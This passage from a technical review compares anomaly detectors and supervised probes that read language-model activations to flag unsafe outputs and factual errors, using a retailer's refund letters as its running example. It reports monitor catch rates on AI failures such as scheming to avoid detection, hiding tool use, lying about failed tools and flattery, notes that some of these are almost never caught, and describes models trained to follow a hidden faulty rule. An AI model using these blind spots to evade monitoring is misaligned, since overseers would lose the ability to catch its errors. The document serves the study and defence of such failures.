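2. Group the codes into clusters with K-means, which assigns each code to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its codes, and repeats.
3. For each cluster, learn a *mask*, a list of ones and zeros that keeps some features and removes the rest. Training minimises the reconstruction error on that cluster plus a penalty for every feature kept.
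4. Adjust the encoder and decoder slightly for each cluster that is large enough, using a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small trainable correction to the weights. This helped on four models and hurt on two, so Chen and colleagues left it out for those two.
5. For a new output with activations a, find the nearest cluster c and compute the score

s = ‖a − D_c(m_c ⊙ E_c(a))‖

Here E_c and D_c are the cluster's encoder and decoder, m_c is its mask, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. In practice, the method also rescales the residual before measuring its length.

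The mask can help detect insults, which a sparse autoencoder trained on broad text otherwise rebuilds well. Suppose an insulting letter falls into the refund cluster and strongly activates a feature for abuse. If the refund cluster's mask removes that feature, the decoder cannot rebuild that part of the activations, and the residual grows.

The other method, FreqMask-KM, scores outputs without a decoder. It keeps the same 25 to 400 features for every cluster, those most often active on safe data, and adds up how far each one is from the cluster's average. If the averages of three kept features are 2, 1 and 0.5 and a letter has 2.1, 0.9 and 3, the letter's score is 0.1 + 0.1 + 2.5 = 2.7. Chen and colleagues found that safe and unsafe outputs in the same cluster activate almost the same kept features, so the score depends mainly on how strongly those features are active.

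The table gives the range of results on the five larger models, each averaged over the three kinds of harm.

| Detector | What raises the score | AUROC | Catch rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnedMask-LoRA | Residual after masking | 0.896–0.919 | 45.0–71.9% |
| FreqMask-KM | Distance from the cluster's average on the kept features | 0.856–0.937 | 26.4–67.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average safe activations | 0.843–0.914 | 40.9–64.1% |
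| Gaussian mixture | Low probability under several overlapping bell curves | 0.861–0.942 | 38.1–72.5% |
| One-class SVM | Falling outside a learned boundary | 0.829–0.886 | 18.5–69.4% |
| DeepSVDD | Distance from a learned centre | 0.389–0.665 | 2.2–11.6% |
| Supervised probe | Resemblance to labelled unsafe outputs | 0.972–0.993 | 90.5–96.4% |

The residual method and the much simpler Mahalanobis distance have AUROCs within 0.004 of each other on four of the five models. The residual method has a higher catch rate on all five, though by only 0.1 percentage points on Gemma 4. On Qwen2, the smallest of the six models, no one-class detector reached an AUROC of 0.8.

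DeepSVDD did worse than guessing on three of the five. Chen and colleagues cite this result as evidence that standard autoencoders perform poorly on activations, but DeepSVDD trains as an autoencoder only at first and does not use reconstruction error as its score. Neither the main results nor the appendix includes a plain autoencoder scored by reconstruction error, or the sparse autoencoder's residual without clusters and masks, so the study doesn't show how well the basic autoencoder detector works on these activations.

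The results may also be slightly optimistic, because Chen and colleagues chose each method's settings by AUROC, which requires labelled unsafe outputs. Some settings greatly affect the AUROC. On Ministral 8B, FreqMask-KM's AUROC was 0.914 with 50 clusters and 0.768 with 100. On Qwen3 8B, it was 0.915 when the method kept 200 features and 0.378 with 50.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose the retailer's model writes 100,000 outputs, of which 500 are bad. Suppose also that its detector matches the residual method's best result, catching 72% of bad outputs and wrongly flagging 5% of good ones. The detector then flags 360 bad outputs and 4,975 good ones, so only about 7% of its 5,335 alarms are real.

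In general, if b is the share of outputs that are bad, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

Raising the catch rate alone does little to increase the share of alarms that are real. Even at the best supervised probe's catch rate of 96.4%, the share would be only 9%. Lowering the false alarm rate helps much more. If the detector caught 40% of the bad outputs at a false alarm rate of 0.5%, it would raise 200 real alarms and about 498 false ones, so 29% would be real.

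A detector can be useful even if only 7% of its alarms are real. Staff would find 360 bad outputs among 5,335 alarms, compared with about 27 among the same number of outputs picked at random. But reading all the alarms would take 89 hours at one minute each. These estimates also depend on the retailer's failures being as easy to catch as the harmful outputs in the ETH Zürich test, which is unlikely for wrong deadlines.

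Bates and colleagues suggest controlling the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false, instead of the share of good outputs flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a standard way to keep this rate at or below a chosen level q. It sorts the m outputs by p-value, smallest first, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the first k outputs.

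This requires many more held-out letters. With 1,000 of them, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001. For 100,000 outputs and q = 10%, the procedure then flags nothing unless about 1,000 outputs score above every held-out letter, twice the number of bad outputs in the example. With 100,000 held-out letters, ten such outputs would be enough.

### Harmless novelty

All these figures measure false alarms only on familiar text. When Chen and colleagues added their two collections of unfamiliar harmless text (about 54,000 everyday scenarios and conversations with a helpful assistant), FreqMask-KM's AUROC ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 across the six models. The residual method's ranged from 0.308 to 0.476, worse than guessing on every model. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the familiar safe outputs, FreqMask-KM flagged 12% to 92% of the new harmless ones.

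Scores have a different scale in each cluster. On LLaMA3 8B, the threshold that gave 5% false alarms overall was above every safe score in 71 of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe outputs. In seven others, it was below the median safe score, so more than half of the safe outputs raised an alarm. If such clusters correspond to particular groups of customers, some groups will get more false alarms than others.

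The retailer could use normal letters alone to set a separate threshold for each cluster. At a 1% false alarm rate, the quantile rule needs at least 99 held-out letters in every cluster, and a cluster of rare enquiries may not have that many. New topics would still cause false alarms, because they have no normal letters to calibrate on.

Chen and colleagues instead corrected the scores with labels. In each cluster, they replaced the score s with a·s + b, choosing a and b by logistic regression to predict whether an output was unsafe. Where a cluster had few labels, a penalty kept a and b close to the values fitted on all clusters together. The labelled sample contained 1% of the unsafe outputs (about 3,100), 1% of the new harmless texts (about 540) and half of the familiar safe outputs held out from training.

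After this calibration, the two methods reached AUROCs of 0.962 to 0.990 and flagged at most 4.1% of the remaining new harmless texts. The correction works because the unsafe and new harmless outputs gather in different clusters, so lowering scores in the harmless clusters need not hide unsafe outputs. On every model, half of the unsafe outputs fell into two to nine clusters and half of the new harmless texts into one to three, and the two groups of clusters did not overlap.

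The calibrated detector now relies on labelled examples. These came from the same kinds of harm and the same two harmless collections as the test, so the result does not show how the detector would handle a third, unfamiliar topic.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, found an even larger effect of harmless novelty. They combined a guard model (a classifier trained on conversations labelled safe or unsafe) with the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations from those of safe conversations. With the threshold set at 1% false alarms on familiar safe conversations, the combination flagged 98.4% of safe conversations translated into Swahili, while the guard model alone flagged none.

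Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the distance cut this to 7.6%, without lowering the average catch rate. The retailer could do the same with its first furniture letters. This fix needs only normal examples, but someone must first notice the false alarms and check that the letters are fine.

### Averages hide the misses

Feng and colleagues tested seven kinds of failure that they had kept out of the training data. The table gives catch rates at a 1% false alarm rate for monitors based on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The last column adds the Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, averaged over its tokens.

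| Failure | Guard model | Guard model with both anomaly scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about a missing or failed tool | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Feng and colleagues report that the average catch rate rose from 38.8% to 45.7% with the combined monitor. Those averages include an eighth test set of familiar unsafe conversations, and both monitors caught about 91% of these. Across the seven unfamiliar failure types alone, the average rose from 31% to 39%, but the combined monitor's catch rate was not close to 39% for any single type.

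The anomaly scores helped most with jailbreaks and hardly at all with the three failures at the bottom. When a model falsely claims that a tool worked, only a few tokens are unusual, so they have little effect on perplexity averaged over the whole conversation.

The ETH Zürich results also depend on the averaging method. In the main results, FreqMask-KM caught 45.7% of unsafe outputs on LLaMA3 8B and 42.9% on Qwen3 8B. In the calibration appendix, the uncalibrated detector caught 13.7% and 0.0%, with the threshold again allowing 5% false alarms on familiar safe outputs. The main results give the three kinds of harm equal weight, while the appendix pools all the unsafe outputs. A large category that the detector almost always misses would explain the gap, although Chen and colleagues do not discuss it.

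### A test protocol

The retailer can use the following steps to test its detector against ordinary failures. They don't cover attacks, because an adversary can adapt to a fixed detector.

1. Fix the detector, its settings and its threshold before scoring any test letters. If the retailer uses labelled failures to choose the settings, those failures should not appear in the test.

2. Collect natural failures. Complaints are one source, but customers don't notice every error, so staff should also read a random sample of letters, whether or not the detector flagged them. If 0.5% of letters are bad, a sample of 10,000 yields about 50 failures, enough to estimate a catch rate near 50% to within about 14 percentage points. Artificial failures, such as altered deadlines, can add to the numbers, but their results belong in a separate column.

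3. Test harmless novelty separately. The set should include correct letters about a new product, in another language and about rare situations such as a dead customer's order. Mixing them with routine letters would hide a high false alarm rate on any one of them.

4. Run a simple baseline on the same inputs, such as the Mahalanobis distance or the distance to the nearest normal letter. If it catches as many failures at the same false alarm rate, the retailer has no reason to maintain the more complicated detector.

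5. Report the catch rate for each type of failure, with the number of examples behind it. A detector that catches 48 of 50 garbled letters and one of 50 wrong deadlines has an average catch rate of 49%, but it is useful only against garbled text. The share of alarms that are real should be calculated from the failure rate in the random sample, because a test set that is half failures makes that share look far too high.

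## Can a detector learn what is true from correct examples alone?

Wrong deadlines are hard to catch partly for practical reasons, such as mistakes in the normal set and embeddings that blur details. Suppose the retailer's staff checked every letter in the normal set, correct letters kept arriving for ever, and the detector had unlimited memory and computing time. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that even then, correct examples alone are often not enough to tell whether a model makes factual errors.

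### The detection game

In the proof, detection is a game with infinitely many rounds. A "language" is the set of all statements that are true in one possible world, and any statement outside the set is an error. The detector is given a countable collection of candidate worlds, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and can look up whether a statement is true in any one of them. It is not told which candidate, K, is the actual world.

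An adversary picks K, the set of true statements, and shows them to the detector one at a time. The statements can come in any order and can repeat, but each must eventually appear. The adversary also picks G, the set of statements that the language model can produce. In each round, the detector receives one statement from K and checks whether G contains certain other statements. It then outputs a verdict on the whole model, either "no errors" (everything in G is true) or "errors" (G contains at least one false statement). The detector succeeds if all its verdicts are correct from some round onward, but it doesn't have to identify that round.

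### A detector that never settles

A small version of the retailer's problem shows how a detector can fail. Let k stand for the statement "we accept returns on day k". With a 30-day deadline, the set of true statements is {1, ..., 30}. The detector is not given the deadline, so the candidates for this set are {1, ..., n} for every n, plus the set of all whole numbers, for a retailer with no deadline. The language model can produce any number, including 500, so it makes errors unless there is no deadline.

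The adversary can defeat every detector as follows.

1. Show 1, 2, 3 and so on until the verdict is "no errors". If that never happens, the adversary lists every whole number. There is then no deadline, and the detector is wrong in every round.
2. Suppose the verdict changes after 40. Repeat the numbers 1 to 40 until the verdict is "errors". If that never happens, the true statements are those of a 40-day deadline. The model is then wrong about day 41, and the detector never notices.
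3. Show 41, 42 and so on until the verdict is "no errors" again, then repeat old numbers until it is "errors", and continue in this way for ever.

If the detector gets stuck at any stage, it stays wrong. If it never gets stuck, the adversary shows at least one new number in every cycle and so eventually shows them all. In that case there is no deadline and the model makes no errors, yet the detector keeps returning to the verdict "errors".

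The argument applies to any detector, including an autoencoder or a discriminator, because it does not depend on how the detector works. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) makes the same point about an older theorem with a similar proof, which some readers had wrongly thought applied only to learners without built-in biases. A bias can help in some worlds but fails in others. For example, a detector that takes the largest number so far as the deadline eventually gets every finite deadline right, but if there is no deadline, it wrongly reports "errors" forever. If the no-deadline world were removed from the collection, this detector would succeed in every remaining world.

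### Why detection is as hard as identification

The older theorem comes from a 1967 paper by E. Mark Gold on *identification in the limit*. In this problem, a learner reads examples from an unknown language and has to settle on the correct language from a known collection. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for a countable collection if and only if identification is possible, by turning a solution to either problem into a solution to the other.

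A detector can be built from an identifier by treating the identifier's current guess as the true world. In round t, the detector checks the first t statements in a fixed list of all statements and reports "errors" if the model can produce any that are false in the guessed world. Once the guess is right and the detector has reached the first false statement the model can produce, its verdict stays right.

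An identifier can use a detector to test each candidate world as if it were the model's output. It discards any candidate that lacks a statement it has already read, then picks the lowest-numbered remaining candidate for which the detector reports no errors. Discarding candidates would not be enough without the detector, because a world that contains every true statement plus some false ones would never be discarded. If the deadline is 30 days, for instance, no true statement contradicts a 40-day deadline.

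Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that identification is possible exactly when every world has a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its true statements that no smaller world within it fully contains. A 30-day deadline has the tell-tale {30}, because no shorter deadline includes day 30. The no-deadline world has no tell-tale, because any finite set of days has a largest member, m, and so also fits a deadline of m days. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) adds that the learner must also be able to compute the tell-tales.

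Some infinite collections meet the condition. One consists of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2 and so on. The smallest multiple of i is i, so the smallest number seen eventually identifies the world. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly give this collection as one where detection is impossible. The mistake does not affect their proof, and many other collections do fail the condition. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, point out that even the regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, are not identifiable as a collection.

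Producing true statements is easier than detecting false ones. Kalavasis and colleagues illustrate this with the sets {i, i+1, i+2, ...} for every integer i, plus the set of all integers, any of which could be the set of true statements. After seeing 7, a generator can safely produce 8, because every set that contains 7 also contains 8. But no detector can succeed on this collection, because any finite set of examples fits both the set of all integers and the smaller set that starts at the lowest example.

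A generator has a harder task when it serves as a detector by measuring how far a statement is from its closest sample. To separate true statements from false ones perfectly, it must be able to produce every true statement and no false ones. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a generator can learn to produce all the unseen true statements, and nothing else, exactly when identification is possible. Allowing it to miss finitely many true statements helps with some collections, but not with the regular languages.

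### Adding false examples

Karbasi and colleagues then require the adversary to show every statement, true or false, with a correct label. With a 40-day deadline, for example, the adversary must eventually reveal that day 41 is too late. This change makes detection possible for every countable collection. In each round, the detector checks whether the model can produce any statement labelled false so far, and reports "errors" if it can and "no errors" otherwise. If the model makes no errors, the detector is right from the start. If the model can produce a false statement, that statement eventually appears with its label, and the detector is right from then on.

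This detector only looks statements up in a list, so it cannot recognise a false statement that nobody has labelled. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a detector needs and whether detection still works when some labels are wrong. They see the result as support for training language models on human feedback. This claim goes further than the theorem, because the proof relies on a label for every possible statement and people can label only a tiny share of them.

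Correct letters can also show which statements are false. The deadline example includes only statements that accept a return. Suppose it also included refusals, such as "we do not accept returns on day 41", and every world either accepted or refused returns on each day. Some statements would then be true with a 40-day deadline but false without one, and no world's set of true statements would contain another's. Detection would be possible from true statements alone, because each one would rule out its opposite.

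The impossibility therefore depends on the normal set containing no statements about what is false. Some refund letters contain refusals, but a detector can use them only if it can identify which other statements they contradict. The distance between two statements' embeddings does not show whether they contradict each other.

### What the theorem assumes

The problem remains even without what looks like the most artificial assumption, that an adversary chooses the order of the examples. Karbasi and colleagues say that their results carry over to randomly drawn examples, using techniques like those in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024). The detector then has to work for any distribution of examples, including one in which returns after day 30 are allowed but rarely mentioned.

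The retailer may know more than that. If later returns were allowed and at least 1% of correct letters mentioned them, the chance of seeing no mention in 1,000 independent letters would be at most 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. A retailer that saw none could reasonably act as if later returns were not allowed, though it could not be certain.

The theorem is also about collections of worlds rather than any single task, so it does not prove that a particular autoencoder will fail on refund letters. Johnson notes that a collection with only one language is trivially learnable, since the learner can always name that language. Every finite collection has tell-tales, so if the refund policy must be one of 20 known versions, detection is possible in the limit. But this guarantee applies to a detector that compares statements with the 20 policies. An autoencoder does not make that comparison,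 so a short list of possible policies does not guarantee that it will work. In the four-letter example, it gave the wrong deadline a lower score than the correct one.

The theorem also assumes that the verdict covers the whole model, so a single false statement in G makes "no errors" wrong. Judging statements one at a time is trivial in the limit, because the detector can flag every statement that has not yet appeared among the true examples. Each true statement eventually appears and no false one ever does, so the detector is eventually right about each statement. But it flags every correct letter it has not already read, which makes it useless to the retailer. The retailer needs a detector that accepts new correct letters and rejects new wrong ones after a limited number of examples. The theorem does not settle whether one exists for refund letters.

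Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying a less strict question, whether the share of errors exceeds some limit. In the deadline example, a detector can answer this question if the share weights each answer by how often the model gives it. Suppose the limit is 1%, and 1% of the model's answers name a day after day 30, while more than 1% name day 30 or later. One true statement that a return on day 30 is accepted proves that the deadline is at least 30 days, so at most 1% of answers are wrong. Until that statement appears, the detector reports that the share is above 1%, which is correct if the deadline is shorter than 30 days.

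In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) studied a similar relaxation for generators but did not study detectors. They found an uncountable collection for which no generator can stop making errors altogether, but some generator can make them at a rate that falls to zero.

The game also leaves out prompts, but whether an output is true can depend on the prompt. For example, the truth of "you have 30 days" depends on which product the customer asked about. Karbasi and colleagues expect their results to extend to prompts, but leave this for future work.

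Finally, the game has no time limit, so faster computers cannot overcome the impossibility result. The lack of a limit also makes the positive result weaker, because the detector is only guaranteed to be right eventually and may still make mistakes for as long as the retailer uses it.

### Whether activations could help

The theorem might not apply to a detector that reads activations. In the game, the detector can check only which statements the model produces, not what happens inside the model. The adversary's strategy works because the detector cannot tell a 40-day deadline from no deadline while it sees the same numbers in both cases. If the model had learned the real deadline from other data, its activations might differ between the two cases, and the detector could use that difference to tell them apart.

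A one-class detector could use activations to learn what is true only if they differed between true and false statements. They might differ when the model is unsure of a deadline, but if it learned an outdated policy, it may process the wrong deadline just like a correct one. The difference would also have to be the same for new products and questions, or true examples about shirts would not help the detector judge statements about headphones.

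The detector would then have to pick up the difference without training on any false statements. Suppose the activations for true statements are 4,096 independent numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and a false statement shifts one particular number by 5. A supervised probe trained to read that number separates true from false almost perfectly. A one-class detector that adds up the squared distances from the averages gives true statements a mean score of 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. False statements score only 25 points higher on average, so the detector's AUROC is about 0.58.

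An autoencoder could do better if its code captured most of the ordinary variation and left the shift in the reconstruction error, but its training does not encourage this. Even if the shift appeared in the error, the detector would work only if correct letters on new subjects produced smaller errors than false statements.

Some of the evidence that activations reflect truth comes from detectors trained with labels. Karbasi and colleagues cite a classifier by Azaria and Mitchell that detects false statements from a model's activations, and point out that it was trained on sentences labeled correct or incorrect. Its success supports the idea that activations contain information about truth, but not that a one-class detector, trained only on correct examples, would find it.

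Comparing a statement with its opposite could reduce the need for labels, since exactly one of the two is true. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that see such pairs without knowing which statement is true. With error-free data, these learners can identify the right world for strictly fewer countable collections of possible worlds than learners that see true examples. For example, if two worlds have no true statements in common, one true example tells them apart, but pairs that contain one true statement from each world fit both.

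Activations could likewise separate the members of each pair into two groups without showing which group contains the true statements. The retailer's checked letters could identify that group, provided that true statements about new products also fell into it.

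## How well these detectors find factual errors

Correct examples alone often aren't enough to determine what is true, but a one-class detector could still find many factual errors if a model's activations look unusual when the model makes them. Few researchers have tested this directly. Most detectors that look for factual errors in activations learn from labelled mistakes instead.

### An autoencoder trained on truthful answers

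The most direct test is Wagner's (2025) master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Unmasking Hidden Defects in AI with Anomaly Detection in LLM Representation Space*. Wagner trained autoencoders only on activations from truthful answers and treated a high reconstruction error as a sign of a factual error. The activations came from the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a language model takes as input and adds to.

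Wagner found that factual errors show up as anomalies at single tokens, especially in the middle and later layers. An autoencoder that processed one token at a time did better than detectors that processed whole sequences. This supports scoring each token of a letter separately, since averaging the scores dilutes the signal from a single wrong date.

The autoencoder was most reliable on severe factual errors and weaker on minor or incomplete ones. The headphones letter has one wrong number in otherwise correct text, so it may be one of the harder cases, even though the mistake can make a customer miss his refund.

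Wagner's summary of the thesis calls the performance strong but gives no AUROC or catch rate. It reports that the method transfers well across tasks and models, but also lists transfer between models as an open problem, along with the choice of layer and threshold. The thesis is evidence that reconstruction error can respond to false statements, but it does not show how many of them the retailer would catch at a tolerable false alarm rate.

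### Scanning for groups of false statements

An earlier method also needs no false examples, though it isn't an autoencoder. *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (Rateike, Cintas and colleagues, 2023) compares activations from a batch of unlabelled sentences with those from a reference set of true sentences. It computes a p-value for each activation in each unlabelled sentence against the reference set, in the same way as for an alarm threshold.

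If a batch contains only true sentences, about 5% of its p-values should be below 0.05. The method searches for a set of sentences and activations with far more small p-values than that. For a set with N p-values, of which n are below a level α, the score is

|n − αN| / √(Nα(1 − α))

Ten sentences and 100 activations give 1,000 p-values. About 50 should be below 0.05 by chance. If 120 are, the score is the excess of 70 divided by the standard deviation of 6.9, or about 10. False sentences raised some activations and lowered others, so one version of the method scans for high and low values separately and flags every sentence that either scan finds.

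The test used statements such as "Nakuru is a city in Kenya", which is true, and "Surrey is a city in Kenya", which is false. Each batch had 800 statements, 80 of them false. On layer 20 of OPT, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, the scan flagged about 107 statements, of which 48 were false. A supervised classifier flagged about 180, of which 59 were false. The scan missed more false statements than the classifier but raised about half as many false alarms. On BERT, an older and much smaller model, only about a tenth of the flagged statements were false, which is no better than picking at random.

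The classifier was trained on statements about other topics, which made its task harder. The results also depended on the layer. On OPT's layer 24, the scan's precision (the share of flagged statements that were false) rose to 69%, but precision varied widely between batches, and the scan found only 42% of the false statements.

For the retailer, the main limitation is that the method searches for a group of similar anomalies in a batch. It could search a week's letters for a recurring error, but it isn't designed to judge a single letter before it goes out. OPT also processed existing statements rather than generating its own, and a model's activations may differ between generating a wrong deadline and processing one from another source.

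### When the dataset gives away the answer

Published AUROCs for detecting factual errors are often above 0.85. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, argue that flaws in the test datasets explain much of this performance. They ran 22 detectors on six datasets using Llama-3.3-70B. They ran only a handful of the detectors on 11 other models, using two of the datasets.

In four of the datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions), the prompt contains both a correct answer and a false one, so a detector could pick up differences in wording instead of anything to do with the model's knowledge. To measure those differences, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that compares only the words of the false and reference answers, giving rare words more weight. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.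 The baseline can't be used as a detector in practice because it needs a reference answer, which real use doesn't provide.

A high score for the baseline does not prove that the other detectors use the same differences. SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's supervised classifier, had an AUROC of only 0.54 on HaluEval despite the leak. There is better evidence that DRIFT, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own supervised probe, uses them. DRIFT classifies answers by the changes in activations between layers, and its AUROC on HaluEval fell from 0.96 with the leaked answers to 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely.

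The other two datasets are meant to be free of the leak. HaluBench contains questions from several fields, and another language model judged the answers. RAGTruth contains answers based on supplied documents, and human experts marked the errors in those answers. The table shows AUROCs for some of the 22 detectors and the word baseline on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Detector | What it uses | Needs labelled errors | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
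|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Activations at one layer | Yes | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT | Changes in activations between layers | Yes | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Activation variance | Differences in activations across ten answers | Yes | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Perturbation contrast | Activations for answers before and after artificial damage | No | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| HaloScope | Error after linear compression of activations | No | 0.67 | 0.51 |
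| MIND | Activations, with uncertainty standing in for labels | No | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Contradictions among ten answers | No | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| INSIDE | Spread of activations across repeated answers | No | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word baseline | Words shared with the reference answer | No, but needs the reference answer | 0.77 | not tested |

On HaluBench, SAPLMA and DRIFT reach 0.91, clearly above the methods without labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that the methods without labels are near chance, which is too strong for HaloScope and MIND at 0.67. A bigger problem is that the word baseline reaches 0.77, so some of the 0.91 may come from wording. Hussain and Kantarcioglu put this baseline at about 0.50 for datasets without the leak, but their detailed results show that wording separates many correct and false answers on HaluBench too.

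They report that every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their detailed results include 0.78 for activation variance and 0.39 for PRISM, another supervised detector. They do not explain the 0.78, which would make activation variance by far the best detector on that dataset. Most of the other differences could be noise. If the test used a fifth of the 500 RAGTruth answers, as the stated split implies, a detector guessing at random would score between about 0.44 and 0.56 two-thirds of the time. Some other figures also conflict, such as DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu, which is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another.

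RAGTruth predates Llama 3.3, so its labels must describe answers that other models wrote. Llama-3.3-70B processed those answers as input, and its activations may contain less information about the errors than the activations of the models that wrote them.

None of the 22 detectors is an autoencoder trained only on truthful answers. HaloScope comes closest. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe its score as the error left after keeping only the main directions in the activations, which is what a linear autoencoder computes. However, *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) describes HaloScope as learning from unlabelled model answers, which would include false ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also stored only one vector per layer for each answer, which could have lost a signal at a single token. HaloScope's 0.67 is therefore a poor guide to how well Wagner's autoencoder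 would do on HaluBench.

Perturbation contrast resembles the discriminators that learn from damaged text. It alters both correct and incorrect answers, for instance by swapping names, changing numbers or reversing negations, and trains a small network on how the activations change. When it changed only numbers, its AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.53. Letters in which the retailer has swapped 14 for 30 may therefore be a poor substitute for the model's own mistakes, although a score this close to guessing on so few answers is weak evidence either way.

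### Models trained to follow a faulty rule

Ordinary datasets don't record why a model gave a false answer. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) created errors with a known cause by training Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions that mention a character, such as whether the character thinks a city's population is above a given number. The models learned to answer correctly when the character had one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to follow an unreliable rule when the character had one of 16 "Bob-like" names.

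The main detectors were one-class detectors, trained only on activations from easy questions with Alice-like names. They were tested on hard questions with new names, where the Bob-like cases were the anomalies. To succeed, a detector had to recognise the faulty rule without having seen it, while ignoring the harmless change from easy to hard questions.

On arithmetic, at least one detector reached an AUROC of 0.97 or more on every task with both models. On the other subjects, results depended heavily on the model. The average AUROC over all detectors was 0.91 for Mistral and 0.49 for Llama on questions about city populations, and 0.49 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama on judging the sentiment of a text. Llama never properly learned the faulty rule on three other subjects, so there was little to detect, but it did learn the rule for populations and sentiment.

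Johnston and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to count the features that were active on a test question but had never been active in training. They did not score anything by reconstruction error. On Llama, the feature count had an average AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations. The two methods' AUROCs correlated at 0.99 across datasets and layers, so the sparse features offered no clear advantage.

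These detectors also respond to the rule rather than to false answers. The unreliable rule often gives the correct answer. On those questions, the Mahalanobis distance separated Bob-like from Alice-like cases slightly better (0.828 on Mistral) than on questions where the rule gives an incorrect answer (0.790). If the task were to find false answers, many of these detections would be false alarms.

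Some detectors may have worked partly by recognising the names. In a research update, EleutherAI, Johnston and Belrose's research group, reported an average AUROC of 0.95 for an earlier version in which the only names were Alice and Bob. The same method did significantly worse with more varied names. The best one-class detector on Mistral then reached 0.87, and a method that also used statistics from the unlabelled test questions reached 0.94.

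For the retailer, these results suggest that a detector is more likely to catch an error that comes from an unusual process. If an update makes the model answer some customers by a different rule, the change might be visible in the model's activations. The activations are less likely to reveal a wrong deadline that the model has learned.

### Sparse autoencoders with labelled errors

A detector can contain a sparse autoencoder without being a one-class detector. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, used a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features, about 30 of them active at a time, on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. They first averaged the features over factual answers to get a centre, μ. For activations r with features f(r), they computed

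‖f(r) − μ‖²

"Geometric potential energy" is the paper's name for the squared distance from the average factual answer. This distance could serve as a one-class score on its own. False answers were further from the average than factual ones, with little difference in early layers and a large one in late layers. The reported difference was 1.64 standard deviations, which would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.88 if both groups followed bell curves of equal width.

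The finished detector is a supervised probe and does not use the reconstruction error. It uses known false and factual answers to find the layers where the distance grows most. It then keeps the 100 features that most strongly push the model towards the wrong token and away from the right one. A logistic regression trained on labelled examples classifies answers by those features.

Chen, Fan and colleagues report that their detector outperforms earlier ones on HaluEval and on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's word baseline reached 0.98 on HaluEval, so a high score there could partly reflect wording. TriviaQA is a better test because the detector was not trained on it.

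### Errors that a model repeats

Some detectors look for factual errors by sampling several of the model's answers to the same question. *Semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers to the headphones question give 30 days five times, 14 days three times and 21 days twice, the entropy is 1.03. If all ten give 30 days, the entropy is 0, and the detector treats the answer as reliable.

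Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors of this second kind. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. The table shows the range of AUROCs over four models and two sets of questions.

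| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Supervised probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Supervised probe with a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The supervised probe was the best single-model detector, but self-consistent errors lowered its AUROC too. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found a similar problem on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common myths. Activation variance had an AUROC of 0.27 because the model's activations varied less when it repeated a myth.

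Tan and colleagues did not test an autoencoder or any other one-class detector. Self-consistent errors would probably be especially hard to catch for a detector trained on the model's past output, because the same mistake would appear repeatedly in the data it learns to treat as normal. Wagner's approach of training only on truthful answers removes those repeated mistakes, but the detector can still catch an error only if its activations differ from those of a true answer.

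A second model can help because different models tend to make different mistakes. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Tan and colleagues fed each answer to a second model, trained another probe on that model's activations, and combined the two scores:

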